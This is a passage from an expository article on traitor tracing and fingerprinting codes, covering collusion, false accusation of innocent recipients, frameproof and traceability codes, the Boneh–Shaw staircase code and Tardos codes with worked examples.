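# Traitor tracing and the protection of innocent recipients from false accusation

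## Leaked copies, colluding recipients and the ways an innocent can be named

Traitor tracing is the branch of cryptography that studies how to find the source of a leak. A distributor gives many recipients the same film, program, decryption key or machine-learning model, but makes each copy slightly different. If a copy later turns up somewhere it shouldn't, the distributor uses the differences to trace it to its recipient. These differences are called marks, and the symbols that the marks in one copy represent form that recipient's codeword. When the marked object is a file, many authors call the technique fingerprinting.

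Tracing gets hard when several recipients compare their copies, because they can then find the marks and mix or blur them. A recipient who helps to make the leaked copy is a colluder (much of the literature says "traitor"), a group of colluders is a coalition, and every recipient outside the coalition is an innocent. A distributor who applies a careless tracing method to a blurred codeword may accuse an innocent.

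### Marked content and marked keys

When the content itself leaks, the distributor has to mark the content. *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* (Boneh and Shaw, 1998), first presented at the Crypto conference in 1995, gave a general, collusion-resistant method of assigning codewords to software, documents, music and video.

A pay-television broadcaster sends one encrypted signal to everybody and sells the keys, so Chor, Fiat and Naor (1994), in *Tracing Traitors*, marked the keys instead of the content. Each subscriber gets a different set of keys, and every set decrypts the same broadcast. The leak is typically a pirate decoder, a device or program built from colluders' keys that decrypts for people who have not paid. Tracing aims, in the words of the later journal version, *Tracing traitors* (2000), "to reveal the source of its decryption keys". Giving every subscriber one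 unrelated key would make tracing trivial, but, as Naor and Pinkas (1998) point out in *Threshold Traitor Tracing*, the broadcaster would then have to send something extra for each subscriber with every message. Practical schemes therefore give subscribers overlapping sets from a common pool of keys, and colluders can mix keys from several sets much as they would mix marks.

Pfitzmann and Waidner (1997), in *Anonymous Fingerprinting*, call traitor tracing the equivalent of fingerprinting for keys, and report that the 1994 tracing techniques were the basis for the 1995 fingerprinting codes. Fingerprinting codes can also be used to mark keys, but Naor and Pinkas calculate that using the Boneh–Shaw code this way, with protection against k colluders, would give each user k⁴ times as many keys as the best 1994 scheme.

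Marking the keys, unlike marking the content, does not help trace a colluder who decrypts the film and passes on the film itself. Naor and Pinkas accepted this weakness because running a pirate station is expensive and risky, while selling keys is cheap. Fiat and Tassa (2003), in *Dynamic Traitor Tracing*, called the same assumption the Achilles' heel of key tracing. They went back to marking the content, but changed the marks during the broadcast in response to what the pirates retransmitted. They still thought that limited bandwidth would prevent rebroadcasting over the Internet for some time, but that obstacle has long since gone.

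### Why a serial number is not enough

A well-hidden serial number is enough to identify a leaker who acts alone. The leaker has no other copy to compare with their own, so they do not know which parts to alter.

In a small example, three recipients, Ana, Ben and Cleo, have the serial numbers 1, 2 and 3, which are marked in their copies as the binary codewords 001, 010 and 011. Ana and Ben compare copies. The first mark is 0 in both, so they don't notice it. The second and third marks differ, and they can keep either version of each, which lets them produce 000, 001, 010 or 011. If they leak a copy marked 011, the distributor will find that it exactly matches the codeword of Cleo, who had no part in the leak.

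Better codewords remove this particular danger. Suppose Ana has 100, Ben 010 and Cleo 001, so that each has a 1 where the other two have a 0. Ana and Ben both have a 0 in the third position and cannot change it to a 1, so they cannot produce Cleo's codeword. Codes with this property are called "frameproof" and are covered in the next section. But any two of the three can still release a copy marked 000. Whoever the distributor names could be innocent, because the other two could have made the copy, so the only way to be certain of not accusing an innocent recipient such as Cleo is to name nobody.

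Longer codewords have the same problem. Fiat and Tassa proved that no scheme can identify the coalition with certainty if there are at least as many colluders as different symbols a mark can take, so two colluders are enough when marks are binary. The colluders pick one innocent person and, at each position, publish a symbol that at least two people in the enlarged group hold. Such a symbol always exists because the group has more people than there are symbols. The copy could then have been made without any one member of the group, so the evidence cannot establish whether a particular member is guilty or innocent.

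To aim the attack at Cleo, though, Ana and Ben need to know Cleo's marks wherever their own differ. This is why the distributor draws codewords at random and keeps them secret. *Optimization of Memory Usage in Tardos's Fingerprinting Codes* (2006) lists the colluders' ignorance of innocents' codewords as a separate assumption. Colluders could still guess an innocent's codeword by luck, but the distributor can make this as improbable as desired by adding marks. Schemes with binary marks can only make a false accusation improbable, because ruling it out with certainty requires a larger alphabet of symbols.

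Blakley, Meadows and Purdy (1986) made an early attempt at protection in *Fingerprinting Long Forgiving Messages*, fixing in advance how many copies a pirate would need to erase the marks. Requiring 31 copies out of about 27,000 would have made each fingerprint longer than 10⁵⁰ bits. They also proposed a shorter fingerprint made of three short marks, one each for the sales region, the outlet and the copy. But if two colluders' copies differed in all three marks, the distributor could only narrow the source down to eight copies, six of which belonged to other people.

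### What colluders can and cannot change

The examples above rely on what cryptographers call the marking assumption, which is that colluders can change a mark only where their copies differ. If all the colluders have the same symbol in some position, the leaked copy has that symbol there too.

The reason for accepting the marking assumption depends on what is being distributed. The original reason comes from software. According to *On the Fingerprinting Capacity Under the Marking Assumption* (2006), a digit that differs between two copies must be part of the fingerprint, but one that agrees could be part of the program, and altering it blindly may break the product. *Worst case attacks against binary probabilistic traitor tracing codes* (2009) calls this explanation a misconception for watermarked film or music, where the assumption holds because the colluders lack the secret watermarking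 key and so cannot produce content carrying a symbol they never received.

The software argument works only if random tampering damages the object. This is why Blakley and colleagues required that their messages be "not too forgiving", since otherwise a pirate could obscure the marks with noise. The watermarking argument fails if the key leaks. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on how the marks are engineered, and it cannot be proved from the mathematics of codewords.

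Authors also disagree about what colluders can do in the positions where their copies differ. *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* (Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes four models. Suppose a mark can be A, B, C or D, and in some position the colluders hold B and D between them.

| Attack model | What the colluders can put in that position |
|---|---|
| Restricted digit | B or D |
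| Unreadable digit | B, D or an unreadable symbol |
| Arbitrary digit | A, B, C or D |
| General digit | A, B, C, D or an unreadable symbol |

In this example, the colluders can imitate an innocent who holds C only under the arbitrary model, not the restricted one. Fiat and Tassa defend the restricted model for keys because combining two keys does not normally yield a working third one. They extend it to film segments because a pirate would lack the information needed to make a new valid variant. They concede that a pirate may be able to remove a watermark altogether, with some loss of picture quality, in which case their scheme skips the unreadable segment and waits for the next.

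Škorić and colleagues treat the four models as equivalent when the marks are binary, because colluders whose copies differ in a position already hold both symbols, and the distributor can read an unreadable mark as either 0 or 1.

### Soundness and completeness

A tracing scheme should accuse at least one guilty recipient and no innocent ones. Škorić and colleagues define these two requirements separately and precisely for one family of binary codes, using small probabilities ε₁ and ε₂ that the distributor chooses.

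Soundness concerns the innocent. Take any recipient j, any coalition that does not include j, and any strategy by which that coalition turns its copies into a leaked one. Then

Pr[the distributor accuses j] < ε₁.

Completeness concerns the colluders. Fix a number c, the collusion limit. Take any coalition of at most c members and any strategy. Then

Pr[the distributor accuses no member of the coalition] < ε₂.

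The probabilities are taken over the random choice of codewords and any random choices the colluders make. Because the guarantee covers any strategy, nobody has to guess how the colluders will behave. ε₁ is the risk that one particular innocent recipient is accused, which is smaller than the risk that at least one innocent recipient is accused. The difference matters a great deal when there are millions of recipients.

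Only the second definition includes the collusion limit, so if the coalition is larger than planned, the distributor may catch nobody, but the promise to each innocent still holds. Not every scheme offers this. *Public Traceability in Traitor Tracing Schemes* (Chabanne, Phan and Pointcheval, 2005) restates the 1994 requirement as one that identifies a traitor and protects the innocent "even if up to c traitors collude", which puts both promises under the limit. *New Techniques for Traitor Tracing* (Zhandry, 2020) considers only schemes for decryption keys in which neither promise depends on a limit. Fiat and Tassa wrote that without a known bound on the number of colluders, any method that marks the copies once, in advance, is "completely unreliable". This is fair about catching colluders but too strong about protecting innocents, because codes with the soundness property above exist.

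Completeness requires identifying at least one colluder rather than all of them because, as Naor and Pinkas observe, all the keys in a pirate decoder may have come from a single member of the coalition. The decoder would then contain no evidence against the others.

Most authors treat a false accusation as a far worse error than missing a colluder. An accused recipient may lose the service or face legal action, and Pfitzmann and Waidner call being wrongly found guilty "a fate much worse than losing some revenue". Distributors also have a selfish reason to avoid false accusations. Škorić and colleagues argue that unless false accusations are extremely rare, every accusation becomes dubious and the scheme is unworkable, whereas a distributor who misses the colluders once can collect more evidence from later films. This last point assumes that the colluders keep leaking. A distributor with a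 single valuable object to protect gets only one chance to catch them, so a miss is considerably more serious.

### Four ways to name an innocent

An innocent recipient's codeword can resemble the leaked one by chance. If each copy carries 20 random binary marks, the probability that a given innocent's copy matches the leaked one in all 20 positions is about one in a million. However, the distributor cannot require a perfect match, because colluders blend their marks. If two colluders choose at random between their copies wherever these differ, each will match the result in about 15 positions. If the distributor accuses everyone who matches in 15 or more, roughly 2 percent of innocents will be accused, or some 20,000 in a million. The soundness requirement limits the probability of this kind of error, and longer codewords are the usual way to meet it.

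The second danger is deliberate framing by a coalition, as when Ana and Ben produced 011. Soundness covers this too, since it holds for any strategy, including one meant to incriminate somebody. The protection depends on the marking assumption and on the secrecy of the innocents' codewords, so the proof does not cover colluders who obtain Cleo's codeword from the distributor's records.

The distributor can also frame an innocent recipient, because it knows every codeword and can put anybody's marks into a file. Pfitzmann and Waidner note that in the ordinary kind of scheme, a leaked copy contains nothing that the distributor could not have made up, so it cannot convince a third party. Similarly, a corrupt provider could build a dummy decoder around an honest user's keys and then claim to have discovered it. Naor and Pinkas raise this possibility but reply that there is little evidence of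 service providers doing such things. That is weak reassurance, because a planted copy looks the same as a leaked one. Soundness as defined above assumes an honest distributor, so protecting recipients from a dishonest one requires a different kind of scheme.

Finally, the distributor may test an object that no recipient leaked. Somebody may have stolen the master copy before it was marked, or recorded the same concert independently. A rule that always accuses the recipient with the best match will then always accuse an innocent, because every recipient is innocent. A rule with a fixed threshold does much better, because the soundness proof by Škorić and colleagues uses the fact that the leaked string is independent of the innocent's codeword, and a string read from an unrelated object is independent of every recipient's codeword. The possibility is narrower with pirate decoders, since a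 device that decrypts must have got its keys from somewhere. Under the definition that Naor and Pinkas use, either the provider can trace the decoder to a user or somebody has found a way to break the underlying encryption.

None of this helps a recipient whose copy was stolen, because tracing names the person who received the copy. Formally, the recipient counts as a member of the coalition because the coalition has the copy, so a scheme that names the recipient has worked correctly. Pfitzmann and Waidner promise that an honest buyer who keeps the purchased item secret will not be found guilty. They add that a real trial would have to consider whether someone could have stolen the item, which they class among the "non-technical points".

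## Codes with a fixed collusion limit

When a distributor fixes a collusion limit c in advance, some codes guarantee that the tracing rule never names an innocent recipient as long as no more than c recipients collude. This guarantee requires many versions of each mark, and a single extra colluder can break it. It is impossible with binary marks, so Boneh and Shaw accepted a small probability of error. But their basic code protects innocent recipients against coalitions of any size.

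### Frameproof codes

A code is c-frameproof if no coalition of up to c recipients can produce the codeword of anybody outside the coalition. The codewords 100, 010 and 001 from the earlier example are frameproof for coalitions of any size. The same pattern, with a single 1 in a different place for each recipient, works for any number of recipients, but it needs a million marks for a million recipients.

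Boneh and Shaw shortened this code by combining it with an error-correcting code, which is a set of codewords that differ from one another in many positions. The distributor gives each of the n recipients a codeword of 8c log₂ n symbols from an alphabet of 2c symbols, chosen so that any two recipients agree in less than 1/c of the positions. Random codewords agree in half that many on average, and at this length the probability that some pair reaches 1/c is below 1, so a suitable set exists. The distributor then replaces each symbol with a block of 2c binary marks containing a single 1, whose position in the block identifies the symbol. The total is 2c × 8c log₂ n = 16c² log₂ n marks. For a million recipients and a limit of 10 colluders, that is about 32,000 marks instead of a million.

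Colluders can put the 1 in the right place in a block of an innocent recipient's codeword only if one of them has the same block. For at most c colluders to copy the whole codeword, one of them would have to share at least 1/c of its blocks. No two recipients share that many, so the colluders cannot copy it.

In *Frameproof Codes* (2003), Blackburn applied the same counting argument to marks with more than two versions. If each of L marks can take q values, where q is a prime power no smaller than L, a code can hold q^⌈L/c⌉ recipients, where ⌈L/c⌉ is L/c rounded up. No c-frameproof code can hold more than about c times as many. Ten marks with 11 values each are enough for 14,641 recipients when the limit is 3, but for only 100 when the limit is 10. According to *Quantitative frameproof codes and hypergraphs* (2025), later constructions have matched Blackburn's upper bounds asymptotically,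 which leaves little room for larger codes.

Frameproofness stops colluders from producing an innocent recipient's codeword, but it does not help the distributor find the colluders if they release a word assigned to nobody, such as 000. *Randomized Frameproof Codes* (Anthapadmanabhan and Barg, 2008) solves this problem for software by having the program check its own marks at each launch and run only if they form an assigned codeword. The colluders must then release one of their own codewords, since they can't produce an innocent recipient's, and the distributor can look up whose it is.

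Anthapadmanabhan and Barg's codes also involve a secret random choice, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. Because of the check, their codes need far fewer marks than the best tracing codes of the time for the same large number of recipients. With binary marks, they need about half as many for two colluders, and for five colluders the tracing codes need well over 100 times as many as theirs. But the method works only if the colluders cannot remove the check, so it does not work for a film leaked as an ordinary video file, which does not have to pass one.

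### Codes that identify a colluder

If the leaked object has no built-in check, the distributor has to trace words that were not assigned to any recipient. One approach is to list every coalition of at most c recipients that could have made the leaked word. In an identifiable-parent code, these coalitions always have at least one member in common. The real coalition is on the list, so the common member must be a colluder. However, the number of coalitions to consider grows roughly as nᶜ for n recipients, and with 1,331 recipients and a limit of 2 there are already 885,115 pairs.

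With a traceability code, the distributor can use a simpler rule: compare the leaked word with all n codewords and name the recipient whose codeword matches it in the most positions. If a coalition of at most c recipients produced the word, at least one member's codeword matches it in more positions than any innocent recipient's does, so the named recipient is guilty.

Every traceability code is also an identifiable-parent code, but the reverse is not true. Silverberg, Staddon and Walker's *Efficient Traitor Tracing Algorithms using List Decoding* gives the example of three recipients with the codewords 001, 100 and 200. The first symbol of any leaked word identifies a colluder, because each codeword starts with a different symbol. But the holders of 001 and 100 can together produce 000, which matches all three codewords in two positions. If the distributor counts matches, the innocent holder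 of 200 ties with the two colluders.

Both kinds of code rely on the restricted digit model (colluders use only symbols they hold), which is realistic for decryption keys. The distributor draws a random key for each combination of position and symbol, and gives each recipient the keys for their codeword. As Silverberg and colleagues point out, the list of codewords can then be public, because a colluder who knows that an innocent recipient has symbol 7 in the fourth position still doesn't have the matching key.

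The guarantee fails against a stronger attacker. *Wide-Sense Fingerprinting Codes and Honeycomb Arrays*, by Panoui, shows that only trivial codes of either kind exist if colluders can write any symbol of the alphabet wherever their copies differ. Barg, Blakley and Kabatiansky (2003) proved in *Digital Fingerprinting Codes* that the ability to blank out a mark is enough to cause the same problem. Two colluders whose copies differ everywhere could blank out every mark.

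### The distance condition

The distance d of a code is the smallest number of positions in which any two codewords differ. A code of length L is a traceability code for up to c colluders if

d > L(1 − 1/c²).

Ge and Shangguan (2016) credit this condition to Chor and colleagues in *Good traceability codes do exist*. The proof is short. The condition means that any two codewords agree in fewer than L/c² positions. Suppose that at most c colluders make a leaked word.

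- Every symbol in the leaked word comes from at least one colluder's copy. The colluders therefore have at least L matches between them, and at least one colluder has L/c or more.
- An innocent can match the leaked word in some position only by having the same symbol as the colluder who supplied it. The innocent agrees with each colluder in fewer than L/c² positions. Adding these up over at most c colluders gives fewer than c × L/c² = L/c matches.

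No innocent recipient reaches L/c matches, so the distributor can safely accuse everyone who does, not only the recipient with the most matches.

The dividing line also makes faster tracing possible. Silverberg and colleagues use list decoding, a technique from error correction that finds all codewords within a given distance of a word without comparing them one by one. For suitable codes, the running time depends on c and the logarithm of n instead of on n. They note that quick, repeated tracing can also help a subscriber whose smartcard was stolen. One trace proves little when a card may have been stolen, but theft becomes a less likely explanation if the same person's card keeps turning up after several key changes.

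### An example with 1,331 recipients

Reed–Solomon codes, which compact discs use to correct errors, have the large distances this condition requires. For example, the alphabet can be the numbers 0 to 10, with all arithmetic done modulo 11 (keeping only the remainder after division by 11). Each recipient gets a different polynomial of the form r + sx + tx². Each coefficient has 11 possible values, so the code has room for 11³ = 1,331 recipients. A recipient's codeword is the list of the polynomial's values at x = 1, 2, …, 10.

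Two different polynomials of this form agree in at most two places, so the distance is 8. This satisfies the condition for c = 2, which requires a distance above 7.5. If two recipients collude, at least one of them matches the leaked word in 5 or more positions. An innocent recipient agrees with each colluder in at most 2 positions, and so matches the leaked word in at most 4. The distributor can therefore accuse everyone with 5 or more matches without accusing an innocent recipient.

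For c = 3 the condition requires a distance above 8.88, which the code does not have. The following three colluders can frame the recipient whose polynomial is 0 and whose codeword is therefore all zeros.

| | Polynomial | Codeword | Matches with the leaked word |
|---|---|---|---|
| First colluder | (x − 1)(x − 2) | 0 0 2 6 1 9 8 9 1 6 | 4 |
| Second colluder | (x − 3)(x − 4) | 6 2 0 0 2 6 1 9 8 9 | 3 |
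| Third colluder | (x − 5)(x − 6) | 9 1 6 2 0 0 2 6 1 9 | 3 |
| Innocent | 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 6 |
| Leaked word | | 0 0 0 0 0 0 8 6 8 6 | |

Each of the three colluders has two zeros, all in different places, and the colluders use these for the first six symbols of the pirated copy. For the remaining four positions they use 8 from the first colluder, 6 from the third, 8 from the second and 6 from the first. Every symbol comes from a colluder's own copy, so they obey the restricted digit model. The innocent recipient still matches the pirated copy in 6 positions, while no colluder matches it in more than 4.

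A better tracing rule would not help. Eleven innocent recipients have 8 and 6 in positions 7 and 8, and another eleven, also innocent, have 8 and 6 in positions 9 and 10. The framed recipient could have made exactly this leak with one accomplice from each group, so the evidence fits that coalition as well as it fits the real one.

This trio is not unusual. Three colluders can frame any innocent recipient whose codeword matches each of theirs in two positions, provided that the six positions are all different. Three recipients picked at random can do this to about 11 of the other 1,328 on average. They don't need to see anyone else's copy, because they can work out the possible codewords from the public rule.

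The example also shows that frameproofness alone guarantees little. The code is 4-frameproof because four colluders can match an innocent's codeword in at most 8 of the 10 positions, but three colluders can still make an innocent the best match.

Ge and Shangguan report that the distance condition is necessary as well as sufficient for traceability in Reed–Solomon codes. In 2001, Silverberg and colleagues asked whether identifiable-parent Reed–Solomon codes must also meet this condition. If so, the slower search through coalitions would never allow more recipients. Sin and Kim were still working on the question in *Some New Results on Equivalency of Collusion-Secure Properties for Reed-Solomon Codes* (2013).

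### How many versions each mark needs

Keeping certainty at a higher collusion limit requires more marks and more versions of each mark. To cover 10 colluders with polynomials of the same form, a distributor needs 201 marks, because two codewords can agree in 2 positions and this number must be less than one hundredth of the number of marks. Each mark then needs at least 202 versions, and the smallest suitable number is the prime 211. The resulting code can serve about 9.4 million recipients. Giving each subscriber 201 keys is feasible, but a film studio would have to prepare 211 versions of each of 201 scenes.

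Ge and Shangguan show that with c² symbols or fewer, the distance condition allows at most qL codewords, so the number of recipients can grow only in proportion to the number of marks. The paper cites a 2010 proof by Blackburn, Etzion and Ng that traceability codes that break the distance condition can have exponentially many codewords with alphabets slightly smaller than c², such as 96 symbols for 10 colluders.

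Ge and Shangguan present a construction for every alphabet with more than c symbols, which would reduce this to 11, but their proof has a gap. In the blocks where an innocent's symbol differs from every colluder's, they count the innocent's matches with only one colluder instead of adding up the matches with all c. With three colluders and four symbols, a coalition can use the construction to produce a leaked word that matches an innocent in about 58 percent of positions and each colluder in only about 42 percent. An alphabet of roughly c² symbols is therefore the safer estimate of what certainty requires.

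### Why binary marks rule out certainty

Many kinds of content allow only two versions of a mark. Boneh and Shaw call a code totally c-secure if the distributor can always name a member of any coalition of up to c recipients. They proved that no fixed binary code is totally c-secure when c is at least 2 and there are at least 3 recipients.

The proof is the two-colluder case of the argument by Fiat and Tassa described earlier. Any two of three recipients can produce the majority word, which has in each position the symbol that at least two of the three hold, so the distributor cannot safely name any of them.

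Accusing at random doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the distributor sees the majority word and accuses one of the three recipients at random, with any probabilities. At least one recipient is accused with probability 1/3 or more, and that accusation is false if the other two are the colluders. Barg and colleagues extend this argument to larger coalitions, and then to a distributor that secretly picks its code from a list of K codes. The colluders can guess the most likely code and be right with probability at least 1/K, so with two colluders the distributor fails with probability at least 1/(3K). The error probability can therefore shrink exponentially with code length only if K grows exponentially too.

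### The staircase code

Boneh and Shaw found a simple way to get an enormous number of possible codes. They start from one fixed pattern and hide which mark is which. The pattern has n − 1 blocks of d marks each, and for four recipients it looks like a staircase:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | all 1s | all 1s | all 1s |
| Ben | all 0s | all 1s | all 1s |
| Cleo | all 0s | all 0s | all 1s |
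| Dan | all 0s | all 0s | all 0s |

Before marking any copies, the distributor shuffles the positions of all the marks. The shuffle is secret and is the same for every recipient.

Suppose Ana and Cleo want to frame Ben. His codeword is the majority word of the three, so they could easily write it if the code were fixed and public. They need 0s in block 1 and 1s in block 2. But in both blocks Ana has only 1s and Cleo only 0s, so after the shuffle they can't tell which block a position belongs to. With 214 marks per block, their chance of sorting the 428 positions correctly is about 1 in 10¹²⁷. Adding Dan would not help, because he has 0s in both blocks.

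The same is true for everyone on the staircase. Two neighbouring blocks differ only in one person's copy, and nobody else can tell them apart. The distributor, who knows the shuffle, puts the marks of the leaked copy back in order and applies three rules, where ε is the error it is willing to accept:

1. If block 1 contains any 1s, accuse Ana, because nobody else has a 1 there.
2. If block 3 contains any 0s, accuse Dan, because nobody else has a 0 there.
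3. To test Ben, count the 1s in blocks 1 and 2 together and call the total k. Accuse Ben if block 1 has fewer than k/2 − √((k/2) ln(2n/ε)) of them. Test Cleo in the same way with blocks 2 and 3.

If Ana or Dan is innocent, the marking assumption rules out a false accusation. If Ben is innocent, the colluders can choose how many 1s to write in blocks 1 and 2 combined, but they cannot control how the 1s divide between the two blocks, because the secret shuffle spreads them evenly apart from chance variation. The distributor accuses Ben only if the split is very uneven. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random sampling, the probability that one block falls as far short of its even share as the rule requires is at most ε/2n.

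For n = 4 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.00125 each for Ben and Cleo. If the colluders write 1s in 100 positions across Ben's two blocks, about 50 should land in each, and the distributor accuses him only if block 1 has 31 or fewer 1s. This argument holds for any number of colluders, so Ben's risk is the same even if all the others work together against him.

Boneh and Shaw make the blocks long enough that the distributor always accuses somebody. They set the block length at d = 2n² ln(2n/ε), which in the example is 2 × 16 × ln 800, or about 214 marks per block and 642 in total. Suppose that the distributor accuses nobody. Since Ana escapes, block 1 has no 1s. Since Ben escapes, block 2 can't have many more 1s than block 1, and the third rule limits it to 13. Since Cleo escapes, block 3 has at most 39. But Dan escapes only if all 214 marks in block 3 are 1s. Block 3 can't meet both conditions, so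 the distributor must accuse at least one of the four.

By the same arithmetic, 40 marks per block would have been enough for four recipients, so the formula makes the blocks longer than small groups need. For large groups, the blocks can be shortened much less. Peikert, shelat and Smith, in *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting*, proved that the code cannot be shortened by more than a constant factor. In their attack, all but one of the recipients collude and count how many of them have a 1 at each position. They write few 1s where the count is low and gradually more as it rises, so the share of 1s increases smoothly from block to block. If the blocks are too short, no single increase stands out from chance variation, and the distributor cannot accuse anyone with enough confidence.

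The staircase code can accuse innocent recipients when the marking assumption, which its proof takes for granted, does not hold. A single misread mark in block 1 is enough to accuse Ana. The rules also produce an accusation for any string, so the distributor cannot use them to identify an object that no recipient leaked. An unrelated recording would almost certainly appear to have some 1s in block 1, and Ana would be accused. Boneh and Shaw's bound on false accusations therefore applies only if colluders made the word from their copies and the distributor reads the marks correctly.

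### Fewer marks for limited coalitions

The staircase needs about 2n³ ln(2n/ε) marks, which is impractical for large audiences. For a million recipients and an error probability of 0.01, that is about 4 × 10¹⁹ marks. When Boneh and Shaw can assume a collusion limit c, they therefore use the staircase only as a component of a larger code.

As in the frameproof construction, the distributor first assigns each recipient a codeword over an alphabet of 2c symbols, but here it draws the codewords at random and keeps them secret. It then replaces each symbol with the corresponding codeword from a small staircase code for 2c imaginary recipients, and shuffles each staircase separately. To trace a leak, the distributor applies the staircase rules to each part of the leaked word, which gives one symbol per part, and names the recipient whose codeword matches the most symbols.

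If every staircase works correctly, each recovered symbol belongs to at least one colluder. With at most c colluders, at least one of them must match 1/c or more of the recovered symbols. An innocent recipient's symbols are random and unknown to the colluders, so they match only about 1/(2c) of the recovered ones. With enough parts, this gap reliably distinguishes that colluder from innocent recipients. The total length grows roughly as c⁴ log(n/ε) log(1/ε), so it now grows only logarithmically with the number of recipients.

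The collusion limit matters more here than for the plain staircase. A coalition above the limit can spread the matches so that no colluder reaches 1/c, but the distributor still accuses the recipient with the most matches, who may be innocent. Requiring a minimum number of matches before accusing anyone would avoid this, but the distributor would sometimes accuse nobody.

Even with a limit, protection against 10 colluders among a million recipients takes on the order of a hundred million marks. In Boneh and Shaw's construction, log(1/ε) appears twice in the formula for the length, so when the error ε is already small, doubling the number of marks leaves it well above ε². For any fixed c, Barg and colleagues built codes whose error falls exponentially with length, even when the number of recipients grows exponentially too. Their tracing algorithm does not have to check every recipient and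 runs in time polynomial in the length of the code.

Some methods for marking neural networks still use fixed-limit codes built from block designs. For binary marks, Gábor Tardos later reduced the growth in code length from c⁴ to c², where c is the coalition size, using an accusation rule with a fixed threshold.

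## Tardos codes and why innocents stay protected beyond the limit

Boneh and Shaw's staircase code protects innocent recipients from coalitions of any size but needs far too many marks, and their shorter code loses that protection above the collusion limit. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, introduced a code that protects each innocent recipient from coalitions of any size with on the order of c² log(n/ε) marks, roughly the square root of the length of the shorter Boneh–Shaw code. Tardos makes every mark in every copy random, rather than shuffling a fixed pattern as the staircase code does.

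### Building the code

Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, set out the construction in full. The distributor chooses a collusion limit c and an acceptable risk ε to each innocent recipient, and rounds ln(1/ε) up to a whole number k. It then works as follows:

1. Use m = 100c²k marks.
2. For each position, draw a secret bias p between t = 1/(300c) and 1 − t. To do this, pick an angle r uniformly at random from the range that gives values between these limits, and set p = sin² r.
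3. For each recipient and each position, write a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, independently of everything else.
4. When a copy leaks, look at the positions where the leaked word has a 1. Add √((1 − p)/p) to the score of every recipient who also has a 1 there, and subtract √(p/(1 − p)) from the score of every recipient who has a 0.
5. Accuse everyone whose total score exceeds Z = 20ck.

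Later work has reduced the constants 100 and 20 considerably, but the original values make the arithmetic easy. With a limit of 10 colluders and a one-in-a-billion risk of accusing any given innocent recipient, k is 21, so the distributor needs 210,000 marks and the threshold is 4,200.

The squared sine in step 2 makes biases near 0 and 1 common. Apart from the cutoff at t, the biases follow the arcsine distribution, whose density is 1/(π√(p(1 − p))). About 20 percent are below 0.1 and another 20 percent above 0.9, while only 13 percent lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

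The score depends on how unlikely a match is. If p = 0.1, only one recipient in ten has a 1, so sharing a leaked 1 adds 3 and lacking it subtracts 1/3. If p = 0.9, nearly everybody has a 1, so sharing it adds 1/3 and lacking it subtracts 3. Just counting matches would be misleading, because the leaked word and an innocent's codeword both tend to have 1s where the bias is high.

In the following example, Ana and Ben collude and Cleo is innocent. Their two copies match at marks 2 and 4, so Ana and Ben cannot change these. They take mark 1 from Ana's copy and marks 3 and 5 from Ben's.

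| | Mark 1 | Mark 2 | Mark 3 | Mark 4 | Mark 5 | Original score | Symmetric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias p | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | | |
| Leaked word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2⅓ | 2⅓ |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3½ |
| Cleo | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Ana's original score is 3 + ⅓ − 1, from the three positions where the leaked word has a 1. The original rule wastes evidence by ignoring marks 4 and 5, where the leaked word has a 0. *An improvement of discrete Tardos fingerprinting codes* (Nuida, Fujitsu and colleagues, 2009) uses a symmetric rule, which it credits to a paper by Škorić and others. Where the leaked word has a 0, this rule adds √(p/(1 − p)) for a recipient who also has a 0 and subtracts √((1 − p)/p) for one who has a 1. Ben therefore gains ½ for mark 4 and 2 for mark 5. The symmetric rule doubles the coalition's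 expected total but less than doubles the random spread of innocents' scores, so the distributor needs fewer marks. The rest of this section uses the original rule.

### Why an innocent's score stays low

The colluders don't know Cleo's marks, so their choice of leaked word cannot depend on them. We can therefore treat the leaked word as if it were fixed before the distributor drew Cleo's marks, an approach Steinke and Ullman (2014) use in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*.

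Suppose the leaked word has a 1 in a position where p = 0.1. Cleo has a 1 there with probability 0.1 and gains 3, or a 0 with probability 0.9 and loses 1/3. Her average gain is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0, and the variance is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1. Tardos chose the formula so that the average is 0 and the variance is 1 for every bias. Over 210,000 marks, Cleo's score therefore has an average of zero and a standard deviation of at most √210,000, or about 458. The threshold of 4,200 is more than nine standard deviations above her average.

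A proof still has to bound the probability of such a large deviation. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives 1.2 percent, and that would allow about 12,000 false accusations among a million innocents. Tardos gets a much stronger bound by looking at e^(αS), where S is Cleo's score and α is a small positive number:

- For any u up to 1.7, e^u ≤ 1 + u + u². Let u be α times Cleo's score in a single position. That score has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average of e^u is at most 1 + α², which is less than e^(α²).
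- Cleo's marks are independent of one another, so the averages for the separate positions multiply. The average of e^(αS) is therefore at most e^(α²m).
- Markov's inequality says that a positive quantity with average A reaches B with probability at most A/B. Hence Pr[S > Z] ≤ e^(α²m − αZ).

In the example, α = 1/(10c) = 0.01, so α²m is 21 and αZ is 42. The probability of accusing Cleo is at most e^(−21), or about 0.8 in a billion.

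The argument also shows why the biases need a cutoff. Without it, a position could have a bias of one in a hundred million, and a single shared 1 there would add 10,000 to a recipient's score. In the example the cutoff is 1/3,000, so no single mark can add more than 55, and Cleo would need many chance matches to reach the threshold.

### Why a coalition within the limit gives itself away

To show that the distributor catches a colluder, Tardos adds up the colluders' scores. If c colluders have a total above cZ, at least one of them must have a score above Z. In the example, a total above 42,000 guarantees this for ten colluders.

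Positions where every colluder has a 0 add nothing to their scores, because the marking assumption requires the leaked word to have a 0 there too. Where every colluder has a 1, the leaked word must also have a 1, and all their scores rise. The colluders have a choice only where their copies differ. Writing a 0 there leaves their total score unchanged, while writing a 1 may raise or lower it, depending on the bias.

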